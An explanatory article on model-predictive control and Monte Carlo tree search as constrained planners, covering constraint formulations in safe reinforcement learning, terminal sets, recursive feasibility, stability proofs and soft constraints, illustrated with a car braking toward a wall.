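# Model-Predictive Control and Monte Carlo Tree Search as Constrained Planners

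## How the two planners work and what a constraint can mean

Model-predictive control (MPC) and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) choose actions one at a time by looking ahead. Both need a model, which here means anything that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action, such as equations, a simulator, or a trained neural network. MPC was developed in oil refineries, and MCTS in programs that play the board game Go. Researchers now apply both to vehicles and robots, where a planner has to complete a task while avoiding certain outcomes. The requirement to avoid an outcome is called a constraint. The word has at least four meanings in the literature, and a planner that satisfies a constraint in one sense can badly violate it in another.

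### The receding-horizon loop

A state is the set of quantities from which the model can predict what comes next. For a car driving at a wall, the distance to the wall and the speed are enough. An action is whatever the planner can set at each step, in this case how hard to brake. The objective scores a whole sequence of states and actions, for instance by time lost or fuel burnt. The horizon is the number of future steps the planner considers.

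In a receding-horizon loop, the planner measures the current state and uses the model to compare possible futures out to the horizon. It carries out only the first action of the best future it has found, then measures the resulting state and plans again, with the horizon now ending one step later. A planner that looks ten steps ahead therefore discards the last nine steps of every plan. Re-planning replaces these steps before the system reaches them, which is useful because later steps are less reliable: the tenth rests on ten successive predictions, the first on only one.

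### Origins in the refinery and on the Go board

At every step, MPC searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted objective among those that keep the predicted states and actions within their limits. Control theorists had written about the idea in the 1960s, but much of the industrial method goes back to Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell Oil. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reproduces the thesis proposal he sent to the University of Houston in 1969. Cutler already wanted a controller that would plan its future moves, correct its prediction errors by feedback and allow for the limited range of a valve or compressor. He also observed that plant economics often put a variable's target at its maximum or minimum, so the controller has to approach that value without overshooting.

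In 1973 a strike kept Cutler inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months, where he wrote the program and tried it on the plant. Shell adopted the method, and its engineers presented it publicly in 1979. By 2010 Cutler was describing a controller for an ammonia plant with 41 inputs to set and 160 outputs to control. It ran every ten seconds, and each run needed less than half a second of computing. *Teaching model predictive control* describes the spread of MPC from chemical plants into power systems, robotics and aerospace.

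MCTS builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations from the current state, with more of them on the branches that look good. Chess-style programs had failed at Go, partly because they lacked an accurate formula for scoring a position. Some programmers instead scored positions by averaging the results of random games. In 2006 Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined that averaging with a tree that grows one simulated game at a time. His search is "anytime", meaning it can stop after any simulation and still return a move. His program Crazy Stone did better with more time, winning 25% of its 9×9 games against the established program GNU Go with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen, although matches of 100 games leave considerable room for luck.

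In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced UCT, a rule for dividing simulations among branches, and proved that its estimates converge in a broad class of decision problems that extends well beyond games. Go programs then improved quickly. Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* lists a first Monte Carlo program in 1993, which people did not take seriously, and a win for the program MoGo on the full 19×19 board in 2007. In 2016 AlphaGo, which added neural networks to the tree search, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

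MPC usually works with continuous quantities such as valve openings and uses a numerical solver, while MCTS usually works with a finite list of moves and needs only a simulator to sample from. Both follow the same loop and depend on a model, and re-planning reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. The record in Go is a poor guide to how much model errors matter, because the rules of Go are an exact model of the game. Crazy Stone therefore never met a position that its simulator had ruled out. Cutler, by contrast, had to work out how a furnace behaved from plots of plant data.

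### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a sequential decision problem. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a separate cost and a limit on that cost. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, state the task over $T$ steps as

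$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_r^{t}\,r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_c^{t}\,c_t\Big]\le\Delta .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The discount factors $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ lie between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards and costs count for less. $\Delta$ is the limit on the average total cost.

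In a CMDP, the designer sets the limit on crashes directly. The designer could instead drop the second formula and subtract a penalty from the reward for each crash, but would then have to guess how many minutes of journey time a crash is worth, and would learn the resulting crash rate only afterwards.

Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a fast road leads to a crash with probability 0.10, a slow road never does, and the average crash probability must not exceed 0.05. The best policy chooses each road with probability 0.5. This meets the limit exactly, but every car that takes the fast road still has a crash probability of 0.10, twice the limit.

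### Four limits under one name

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint for systems that learn by trial and error, and prove how several of them relate. The strictest kind is a limit at every step:

$$\Pr\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi\big]=1\quad\text{for every step } t,$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action and $\xi$ is the most that any single step may cost. MPC normally works with limits of this kind.

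A limit on expected total cost is the CMDP constraint already given, here with a single discount factor:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\Delta .$$

A constraint that holds only on average suits costs that average out, such as the fuel bill of a large fleet, but it suits a single battery less well. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its available charge until it reaches a charging station. If that held only on average, the driver could be stranded on many trips. The driver needs the total to stay below the limit on every trip, and Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this requirement into a limit at every step by tracking the remaining budget and letting no step use more than that.

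A limit on failure probability, or chance constraint, ignores the size of the cost and counts the runs that go wrong:

$$\Pr\big[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for at least one } t\big]\le\delta .$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at the bad tail. It is the average total cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, and the constraint puts a ceiling $\kappa$ on it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du\ \le\ \kappa .$$

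$Z$ is the total cost of a run, and $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the value at risk, the level of cost that a fraction $u$ of runs stay at or below. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes uses in finance, medicine and robotics. The notation is easy to misread because that survey uses $\alpha$ for the share of bad cases, while *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses it for a confidence level. On the usual reading, a confidence level of 0.95 corresponds to a 0.05 share of bad cases.

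If a crash has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, an expected-cost limit of 0.05 permits a crash in one run in twenty, while a limit of zero at every step permits none. At a crash rate of one in twenty, the worst 5% of runs are exactly the crashes, so CVaR with $\alpha=0.05$ equals 1, and any CVaR limit below 1 rules the behaviour out. A CVaR limit of 0.5 would require a crash rate of at most one in forty.

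The measures come further apart when accidents differ in size. These three invented controllers all have the same expected cost:

| Behaviour over many runs | Expected cost | Probability of touching the wall | CVaR, worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes the wall every time, at a cost of 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Crashes in 1 run in 20, at a cost of 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Crashes at high speed in 1 run in 200, at a cost of 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 |

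All three satisfy an expected-cost limit of 0.05. Only the last, which has the worst accidents, satisfies a chance constraint of 0.01, and only the scraper satisfies a CVaR ceiling of 0.5. None satisfies a ban on contact at every step.

Chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, so planners often constrain an expected cost instead. If each step in an unsafe state has an undiscounted cost of 1, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds this number, so, as Wachi and colleagues prove, limiting the expected number is a conservative substitute for limiting the probability. The longer failures last, the more conservative the substitute is. For example, a car that spends ten steps off the road in one run in 200 has an expected count of 0.05 but a failure probability of 0.005. If the first failure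 ends the run and incurs its cost once, the two quantities are equal. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the probability of bad states this way.

The argument fails with discounting, because a late crash then counts for less than 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for one choice of cost and a fixed run length, the excess failure probability shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, and a tighter constraint removes it. Even then, every policy that meets the expected-cost constraint meets the chance constraint, but some policies that meet the chance constraint fail the expected-cost version.

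Another weakness of the CMDP limit is that it applies only at the start of the run, which matters more for a planner that keeps re-planning. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a policy can satisfy the limit and still behave unacceptably after certain histories, because low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. They require the expected remaining cost to stay within a bound after every history that can occur. A planner also has to count the risks it has already taken, rather than start with a fresh budget at each re-plan. Kurečka and colleagues note that a 50/50 gamble with a cost of $C$ for losing adds at least $C/2$ to the policy's expected cost, whether or not the gamble is lost. A planner that ignored past risks and took a new 0.05 chance of crashing at each of ten successive steps would crash on about 40% of runs.

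### A car 50 metres from a wall

Consider a car 50 m from a wall. Its brakes slow it by at most 2 m/s², and its planner chooses a new action every second. The state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The action is the acceleration $a$, which cannot go below −2. If the car holds $a$ for one second, the model is

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-v_t-\tfrac12 a_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t,$$

with $v$ never below zero, and the constraint is $d_t\ge 0$ at every step.

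Under full braking the car loses 2 m/s each second, so from speed $v$ it takes $v/2$ seconds to stop. Its speed falls evenly to zero, so it averages $v/2$, and the stopping distance is $\frac{v}{2}\times\frac{v}{2}=\frac{v^2}{4}$. The car can stop within a distance $d$ only if $v^2/4\le d$, or $v\le 2\sqrt{d}$. For $d=50$ m, the highest safe speed is $2\sqrt{50}$, about 14.1 m/s or 51 km/h. At 14 m/s the car brakes for seven seconds and covers 49 m.

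Being clear of the wall now is a much weaker condition than being able to stay clear. Suppose a car at 13 m/s needs 42.25 m to stop and is 50 m from the wall. If it holds its speed for one more second, it has only 37 m left and can no longer stop in time. The crash is then certain, although the distance $d$ will stay positive for a few more seconds.

Now suppose that on one trip in twenty the road is wet and the brakes manage only 1.5 m/s². The stopping distance on those trips is $v^2/3$. A car that starts to brake at 13 m/s stops with nearly 8 m to spare in the dry, but in the wet it needs 56 m and hits the wall at about 4.4 m/s. With a crash cost of 1, an expected-cost limit of 0.05 allows this, and so does a chance constraint of 0.05. A limit at every step requires the car to stop in the wet as well, which lowers the highest safe speed to $\sqrt{150}$, about 12.2 m/s. Any CVaR ceiling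 below 1 on the worst 5% of trips has the same effect here. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold with certainty usually reduce reward; in this case they reduce the approach speed by 1.9 m/s.

### What the model leaves out

These calculations protect the car only because the model includes the wet road. If the model includes only dry roads, a speed of 14 m/s passes all four tests with a predicted cost of zero, and the real car hits the wall on every wet trip. The probabilities and averages in the formulas are taken over futures that the model generates, so a limit of 0.05 bounds the crash rate among those futures, and bounds the real crash rate only as far as the model matches the road. The constraints also can't account for anything missing from the state. If a pedestrian steps in front of the wall and the state holds only $d$ and $v$, no constraint on $d$ and $v$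 will make the car stop short of the pedestrian.

Some constraints have no usable formula. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* separates explicit constraints, which a program can check numerically, from implicit ones, for which the designer has to train a function to judge whether a state and action are acceptable. The condition $d\ge 0$ is explicit, but a requirement that the road surface give enough grip is implicit when grip has to be judged from a camera image. If the trained function misjudges the surface, the planner will use that wrong judgment.

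Re-planning does not stop the car in time at 14 m/s. After one second of braking, the planner can tell from the measured speed that the brakes are weak, but the car needed 65 m to stop on the wet road from the outset. Lowering the limit from 0.05 to 0.001 does not help either if the model gives wet roads a probability of zero, because every plan stays the same.

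## Setting up model-predictive control with hard constraints

An MPC planner can drive the car into the wall even if every road is dry, so that the brakes can always slow the car at 2 m/s² and the planner's model is exact. The planner checks the constraint only at the steps inside its horizon, so a plan can pass every check and still leave the car too little room to stop. The standard remedy is to add a condition on the state in which each plan ends. With that condition and an exact model, a short proof shows that a planner that starts with a feasible plan will have one at every later step.

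### The optimisation problem

Control engineers write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, which they call the input. At each step the planner measures $x$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x,\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in\mathbb{X},\quad u_k\in\mathbb{U},\quad x_N\in\mathbb{X}_f .$$

$N$ is the horizon and $f$ is the model. The stage cost $\ell$ applies to each step and is typically the squared distance from a target state plus the squared size of the input. The sets $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ contain the permitted states and inputs. For the car, $\mathbb{U}$ excludes accelerations below −2 and $\mathbb{X}$ excludes distances below zero. The terminal cost $V_f$ approximates the total stage cost after the horizon, and the terminal set $\mathbb{X}_f$ contains the states in which the plan may end.

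"Cost" here means the quantity that the planner minimises, not the separate safety cost of a CMDP. The sets express safety as hard constraints, so a plan with a predicted state outside $\mathbb{X}$ is infeasible however low its cost.

*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to plan the walking of a simulated humanoid robot. The stage cost is the sum of five penalties, including one for departing from a reference motion and one for swaying the upper body. Inequality constraints keep each joint within its mechanical range, the feet at least a minimum distance apart, and the centre of pressure under the standing foot. Equality constraints prevent the standing foot from sliding and set the ground force on a foot in the air to zero. The terminal cost is the squared distance from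 the reference state at the end of the horizon.

### From a linear model to a quadratic program

A model is linear if $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$ for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. The car's model has this form as long as the car is moving. Every predicted state is then a linear function of the measured state and the planned inputs, so a quadratic stage cost becomes a quadratic function of the inputs. If the limits are linear inequalities too, the planner faces a quadratic program (QP):

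$$\min_{\mathbf{u}}\ \tfrac12\,\mathbf{u}^{\top}H\,\mathbf{u}+g^{\top}\mathbf{u}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G\,\mathbf{u}\le h .$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ stacks all $N$ planned inputs. The matrices $H$ and $G$ stay the same from step to step, while $g$ and $h$ change with the measured state. With the usual cost weights, the objective is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum within the limits and a solver cannot get stuck in a worse local one.

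Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The state is a single number with $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, the input must lie between −1 and 1, the stage cost is $\frac12(x^2+u^2)$, the terminal cost is $\frac12x^2$ and the horizon is two steps. The QP has

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{bmatrix}2x\\x\end{bmatrix}.$$

Without the limits, the best inputs are $u_0=-0.6x$ and $u_1=-0.2x$. At $x=2.25$ these are −1.35 and −0.45, and the first is out of range. Clipping it to −1 would leave the second at −0.45, but the QP's solution is −1 and −0.625. The second input is larger in magnitude because the limit reduces the first. A controller that plans without the limits and then clips its output misses this adjustment.

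Solving the example for every $x$ shows that the controller applies $-0.6x$ when $x$ is between −5/3 and 5/3, and the nearest limit otherwise. MPC with a linear model and quadratic cost always produces a rule made of linear pieces, and for a small system a designer can compute the pieces in advance and store them. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of states, the number of inputs and the horizon, as Rawlings notes, so controllers for larger systems solve the QP at every step.

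Most QP solvers handle the limits in one of two ways. We can illustrate both by minimising $(u-3)^2$ subject to $u\le1$, which has the solution $u=1$.

An active-set solver starts with a guessed list of the limits that hold with equality. It solves the problem with those limits as equations, then checks each one's multiplier, the rate at which the best cost would fall if the limit were loosened. At $u=1$ the slope of the cost is $2(1-3)=-4$, so the multiplier is 4, and moving the limit to 1.01 would lower the cost by about 0.04. A positive multiplier confirms the guess. A negative one means the cost would fall if $u$ moved back inside the limit, so the solver drops that limit from the list. It also adds any limit that blocks its next step, and stops when the list no longer changes. Consecutive MPC problems differ little, so the previous list is usually a good first guess.

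An interior-point solver stays strictly inside the limits. It adds a barrier to the cost, here $-\mu\log(1-u)$, which rises towards infinity as $u$ approaches 1, and reduces $\mu$ in stages. The minimum lies at about $u=0.775$ for $\mu=1$, 0.975 for $\mu=0.1$ and 0.9975 for $\mu=0.01$, while the ratio $\mu/(1-u)$ approaches the multiplier, 4. The solver suits large problems because the number of stages depends only weakly on the number of limits, but it gains less from reusing the previous step's answer.

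### Nonlinear models and local solutions

Once a car can steer, its model is no longer linear, because its direction of motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. The common approach is sequential quadratic programming. The solver starts from a guessed plan, approximates the model and limits as linear and the cost as quadratic around that plan, and solves the resulting QP. It uses the solution to correct the plan, then repeats the procedure around the corrected plan until the corrections are negligible.

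With a nonlinear model, the solver finds a plan that no small change can improve, but this may be far from the best plan. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, the solver may find the best path to its left or the best path to its right, depending largely on the initial guess. The solver can also stop at a plan that breaks a limit and report failure even though a feasible plan exists. Failure to find a plan is therefore weaker evidence of infeasibility for a nonlinear model than for a QP, where a reliable solver can establish that no feasible plan exists.

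Even with a perfect solver, a tiny change in the measured state $x$ can reverse the action. Rawlings plots a smooth cost with two valleys, one deeper for negative $x$ and the other for positive $x$. The best cost changes continuously with $x$, but the best input jumps as $x$ crosses zero.

### The car that plans three seconds ahead

If the car starts at 15 m/s, 50 m from the wall, it needs $15^2/4=56.25$ m to stop, so a crash is already certain. The planner's problem is still feasible with a horizon of three one-second steps and no terminal set. Even without braking, the car covers only 45 m in three seconds, so every predicted distance to the wall is positive.

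Suppose that the planner brakes as hard as it can from the outset:

| Time | Distance left | Speed | Distance covered in 3 more seconds of full braking | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 15 m/s | 36 m | Yes |
| 1 s | 36 m | 13 m/s | 30 m | Yes |
| 2 s | 24 m | 11 m/s | 24 m | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| 3 s | 14 m | 9 m/s | 18 m | No |

At two seconds, the only feasible plan puts the car exactly at the wall, still moving at 5 m/s. This plan satisfies the constraints because a distance of zero is within the limit and no constraint involves the speed. One second later the problem has no solution, and the car goes on to hit the wall at 5 m/s.

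A planner whose stage cost is $(v-15)^2$, the squared departure from 15 m/s, does worse. Holding 15 m/s is feasible and has zero stage cost, so the planner does not brake in the first second. The car is then 35 m from the wall, and three seconds of full braking would cover 36 m, so the problem is infeasible after one second instead of three. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at about 9.2 m/s.

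In an example from Grüne (2015), in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, a short horizon ruins a start from which the system could have stopped in time. Its equations are those of a car with the sign of the distance reversed: $x_1$ is a position, $x_2$ a speed, and

$$x_1^{+}=x_1+x_2+\tfrac{u}{2},\qquad x_2^{+}=x_2+u,$$

where the plus sign marks the next step. Position and speed must stay between −1 and 1 and the input between −0.25 and 0.25. The system starts at position −1 with speed 1. If it brakes fully from the first step, it comes to rest after four steps exactly at position 1. With a two-step horizon and a stage cost of $x_1^2+x_2^2+5u^2$, the best plan brakes at only 0.16, because braking is expensive and the position limit is still out of sight. One step later no feasible plan is left.

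With a three-step horizon, the controller brakes fully and stays within the limits, but the longer horizon only partly explains this. Its constraints would still have allowed a first input of −0.2, which is too weak, and the stage cost pushed the input to −0.25. If the stage cost penalized braking more heavily, the three-step controller could fail as well.

### A condition on the last state

For the car the missing condition is that it can still stop when the plan ends:

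$$\frac{v_N^2}{4}\le d_N .$$

To see what this does, define the margin $m=d-v^2/4$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Substituting the model shows how the margin changes over one second at acceleration $a$:

$$m_{t+1}-m_t=-\Big(1+\frac{a_t}{2}\Big)\Big(v_t+\frac{a_t}{2}\Big).$$

The first bracket cannot be negative, because $a$ is at least −2. The second bracket is the average speed over the one-second step, which also cannot be negative for a car that does not reverse. So the margin never grows. Full braking keeps it constant, and anything milder reduces it.

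The car at 15 m/s starts with a margin of −6.25 m. No plan of any length can raise the margin to zero, so the planner with the terminal condition rejects the start immediately. The warning comes three seconds sooner, although it is still too late to save this car.

The terminal condition is more useful when the car is still safe. At 13 m/s and 50 m, the car has a margin of 7.75 m, so it must not hold its speed for even one more second. Without the terminal condition, a planner may hold that speed, since the car would travel only 39 m in three seconds. With the condition, every feasible plan begins by braking at 0.77 m/s² or more.

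### Recursive feasibility

Recursive feasibility means that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. It holds if the terminal set $\mathbb{X}_f$ lies inside $\mathbb{X}$ and there is a terminal controller $\kappa_f$, a fixed rule for choosing the input, under which every state $x$ in $\mathbb{X}_f$ has an input $\kappa_f(x)$ within its limits and a next state $f(x,\kappa_f(x))$ that is also in $\mathbb{X}_f$.

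For the car, $\kappa_f$ is full braking, which leaves the margin unchanged, so a car that can stop in time can still do so one second later. A car moving slower than 2 m/s stops partway through the second, after $v^2/4$ metres, and stays there.

The proof constructs the next plan from the present one. Let $u_0,u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ be a feasible plan with predicted states $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_N$. The planner applies $u_0$ and, since the model is exact, the system arrives at $x_1$. Now drop the first input and append the terminal controller's:

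$$u_1,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ u_{N-1},\ \kappa_f(x_N).$$

This shifted plan passes through $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and one new state, $f(x_N,\kappa_f(x_N))$. The inputs up to $u_{N-1}$ and the states up to $x_N$ are within their limits because the old plan was feasible. Since $x_N$ is in the terminal set, the appended input is permitted and the new last state is also in the terminal set. The shifted plan is therefore feasible at $x_1$, and the same construction works at every later step. The survey *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne et al., 2000) is the usual reference for this argument and for the stability proof that builds on it.

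The guarantee does not require the plan to be optimal. It holds even if the solver finds only local solutions or runs out of time, as long as the solver starts from the shifted plan and returns that plan when it finds nothing better. But the model must be exact, because the shifted plan may be infeasible if the system arrives anywhere other than $x_1$. Planners that have to cope with disturbances therefore tighten their limits in advance.

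The terminal set determines how much the length of the horizon matters. The simplest terminal set requires the car to be standing still at the end of the plan. The proof holds for this set, but the car can lose only 6 m/s in three seconds, so a three-step planner rejects a car doing 10 m/s with 50 m to go, although it could stop in 25 m. The planner needs a horizon of seven steps to accept a car doing 14 m/s. Rawlings shows that, in general, the set of acceptable starting states can only grow as the horizon gets longer. With the condition $v_N^2/4\le d_N$, a one-step planner already accepts every state from which the car can stop, and a longer horizon improves only the quality of the driving.

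The better terminal set makes the problem slightly harder to solve. Its boundary is curved, so the problem is no longer strictly a QP, but it remains convex and standard solvers handle it well.

### Terminal cost and stability

A feasible plan at every step doesn't mean that the system ever reaches its target. A planner could stay within all its limits and put off the work forever. To exclude this, the terminal cost has to satisfy, for every $x$ in $\mathbb{X}_f$,

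$$V_f\big(f(x,\kappa_f(x))\big)\le V_f(x)-\ell\big(x,\kappa_f(x)\big).$$

Each step of the terminal controller must reduce the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step. Summing these inequalities shows that $V_f(x)$ is at least the total cost of running the terminal controller forever from $x$, so the terminal cost never underestimates the cost of continuing with that controller beyond the horizon.

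Let $V^*(x)$ be the cost of the best plan from $x$, and compare it with the cost of the shifted plan. Shifting saves the stage cost $\ell(x_0,u_0)$. At the far end it replaces $V_f(x_N)$ by the cost of one terminal-controller step plus the terminal cost of the state after it, which by the inequality is no larger. The best plan at $x_1$ costs no more than the shifted one, so

$$V^*(x_1)\le V^*(x_0)-\ell(x_0,u_0).$$

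The best cost $V^*$ falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost. Since it cannot fall below zero, the stage costs over the whole run sum to at most $V^*(x_0)$, so they must shrink to zero. If $\ell$ is zero only at the target and grows with distance from it, the state converges to the target.

A quantity that falls in this way until the system reaches its target is a Lyapunov function. Stability also requires that a system starting near the target stays near it, so $V^*$ must be small close to the target. Rawlings calls this bound the most involved part of the proof.

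His one-variable example has a terminal cost of $\frac12qx^2$. Even with the best terminal input, the inequality can hold only if $q^2\ge q+1$, so $q$ must be at least 1.618. At that value the terminal controller is $u=-0.618x$, which satisfies the input limit as long as $x$ is between −1.618 and 1.618. Each step multiplies $x$ by 0.382, so $x$ stays in this interval, which can therefore serve as the terminal set.

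The example's terminal cost has $q=1$ and fails the test, but its controller still works. Near the target, it applies $-0.6x$, which leaves 40% of $x$ after each step. The inequality is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a controller that fails it may work well but lack a proof of stability.

Many practical controllers are in that position. Cai and colleagues fit the cost weights of their walking robot to data so that the cost predicted over the horizon matches the long-run cost measured in recorded runs. They point out that the terminal cost matters most when the horizon is short, because it has to account for everything that comes later. The robot walked better in simulation, but neither that result nor a good fit to recorded runs proves that the inequality holds for every state in a terminal set.

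The proof also requires a stage cost that is lowest at the target. Plants are often run for a different objective, such as profit per hour. Rawlings notes that $V^*$ is then no longer a Lyapunov function and that constructing one takes extra work.

### Finding a terminal set, or doing without one

For a linear system with linear limits, the designer first solves the control problem without the limits, which gives a rule $u=Kx$, and then computes the largest set of states from which this rule keeps the system within the limits forever. Standard software can compute this set when the system has a moderate number of state variables.

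Nonlinear systems are harder. The usual method is to approximate the system by a linear one near the target, design a rule $u=Kx$ for the approximation, and find a quadratic function $x^{\top}Px$ that decreases at each step under this rule by somewhat more than the stage cost. The terminal set is the ellipsoid $x^{\top}Px\le a$, with $a$ small enough that the extra decrease covers the approximation error and the rule respects every limit.

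The resulting terminal set can be tiny because the error bound has to hold for the worst state in the ellipsoid. A tiny set requires a long horizon to reach, and a planner with a short horizon rejects states that are safe.

The method fails for some systems, such as one Rawlings discusses, $x_1^{+}=x_1+u$, $x_2^{+}=x_2+u^3$. Near zero, $u^3$ is much smaller than $u$, so the linear approximation drops it and the input no longer affects $x_2$. No continuous rule stabilises this system. A planner can still require the plan to end exactly at zero, which makes the terminal set a single point. A one-step plan can reach zero only from the curve $x_2=x_1^3$. Two-step plans can reach it from part of the plane, including (1, 0.5) but not (1, 0), and three-step plans can reach it from everywhere.

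A long horizon can replace the terminal set. Consider the set of states from which some plan of $N$ steps respects the limits. As $N$ grows, this set shrinks or stays the same. Grüne presents a theorem that if the set is the same for $N_0-1$ steps as for $N_0$, it never shrinks again, and a planner with a horizon of $N_0$ or more is recursively feasible without a terminal set. A car limited to 15 m/s can always come to rest within eight steps, so if it has a safe plan for eight steps, it can stay safe forever. The set therefore stops shrinking at eight steps, and a nine-second horizon is enough, which is three times as long as the one that failed.

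Grüne presents a second theorem that applies even when these sets can't be computed. It guarantees that a long enough horizon exists if the cost of the best plan never exceeds a fixed multiple of the smallest stage cost at the current state. But he warns that a tight value for the constant used in such horizon estimates is difficult if not impossible to compute in general. In practice, designers lengthen the horizon until simulations stop failing, which gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

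The designer can also drop the terminal set and multiply the terminal cost by a large factor. The best plan then still ends in the terminal set, as long as the cost from the starting state is not too high. The designer still needs a suitable terminal cost and controller near the target, but the solver has one fewer constraint.

In *Recursive feasibility without terminal constraints via parent–child MPC architecture*, Surma and Jamshidnejad (2026) divide the work between two planners. The "parent" has a long horizon, a simplified linear model and longer time steps. The "child" has a short horizon, the nonlinear model and shorter steps, and it chooses the inputs. A tube of fixed cross-section surrounds the parent's predicted path, wide enough to allow for what the linear model leaves out. The child must stay inside the tube but otherwise optimises freely, with no terminal constraint of its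 own. When the child's predicted state reaches a fixed region around the target, a simpler controller can take over.

In two case studies, one linear and one nonlinear, this arrangement cut solver time by up to a factor of eight compared with a standard robust MPC scheme, and performance stayed within 3% of that scheme's. The title slightly overstates the method, since Surma and Jamshidnejad say that the parent still has a terminal constraint. The gain, they say, is that a terminal set is much easier to find for the parent's linear model. The method also requires that the real dynamics consist of a linear part plus a nonlinear part whose rate of change has a known bound. If that bound is large, the tube is wide and may not fit inside the limits.

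### Soft constraints and exact penalties

A gust of wind or a sensor fault can still take a real system out of the feasible set. The solver then returns no input, but the controller must still set the valve or the brake. Designers commonly handle this by making some of the constraints soft. They replace a limit $g(x)\le0$ with $g(x)\le s$, where the slack variable $s\ge0$ measures the violation, and add a penalty on $s$ to the cost.

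How the penalty grows with $s$ makes a great difference. Take the earlier problem of minimising $(u-3)^2$ with $u\le1$, and soften the limit with a linear penalty of weight $\rho$:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\ (u-3)^2+\rho s\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\le1+s,\quad s\ge0 .$$

With $\rho=2$ the solution is $u=2$, which is over the limit. As $\rho$ rises, $u$ falls until it reaches 1 at $\rho=4$, and it stays there for any larger weight. This threshold equals the multiplier found earlier. The multiplier is how much a small violation reduces the original objective per unit, so once the penalty per unit is at least as large, violating the limit no longer improves the total. A penalty with this property is exact, meaning it gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be satisfied. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski,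 2000) covers exact penalties for MPC.

A quadratic penalty $\rho s^2$ is never exact here. Its solution is $u=1+2/(1+\rho)$, which exceeds the limit by 0.4 at $\rho=4$ and by about 0.02 at $\rho=100$. A small enough violation always lowers the total objective, because its squared penalty is smaller than the reduction in the original objective. Designers often combine linear and quadratic penalties, using the linear term to make the penalty exact and the quadratic term to discourage large violations.

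The threshold that the weight must exceed depends on the state, which makes the weight hard to choose. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 15 m/s, with the stage cost $(v-15)^2$, a three-step horizon and a softened terminal condition, $v_N^2/4\le d_N+s$. The smallest possible slack is 6.25 m, and only full braking achieves it. At the start, a weight of 12/7, about 1.7, is enough to make full braking the best plan. The threshold rises to 3.3 one second later, at 13 m/s, and to 5.6 a second after that, because the car is further below the speed that the stage cost favours and easing off the brakes reduces that cost by more. A designer who tested a weight of 2 only at the starting state would see full braking there and miss that the car eases off the brakes a second later. The weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all the states that the system may visit. A designer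 who doesn't know that number can use a very large weight, but this may cause numerical trouble in the solver.

Designers usually soften limits on states but keep limits on inputs hard, because an actuator such as a brake can't exceed its maximum force. When several limits are soft, their penalty weights also determine which is violated first. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* recommends softening limits that concern performance, because hard ones can make the controlled system unstable. This can happen because some systems need inputs that grow from step to step to hold an output exactly at its limit. According to the same paper, designers usually choose how much to soften by trial and error, and it offers a theoretical framework for making that choice.

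A planner with soft constraints still needs the terminal condition. If the car's planner has only a soft limit on the distance to the wall and looks three seconds ahead, the car can hold 15 m/s at 50 m from the wall without penalty, however large the penalty weight, because no predicted state breaks the limit.

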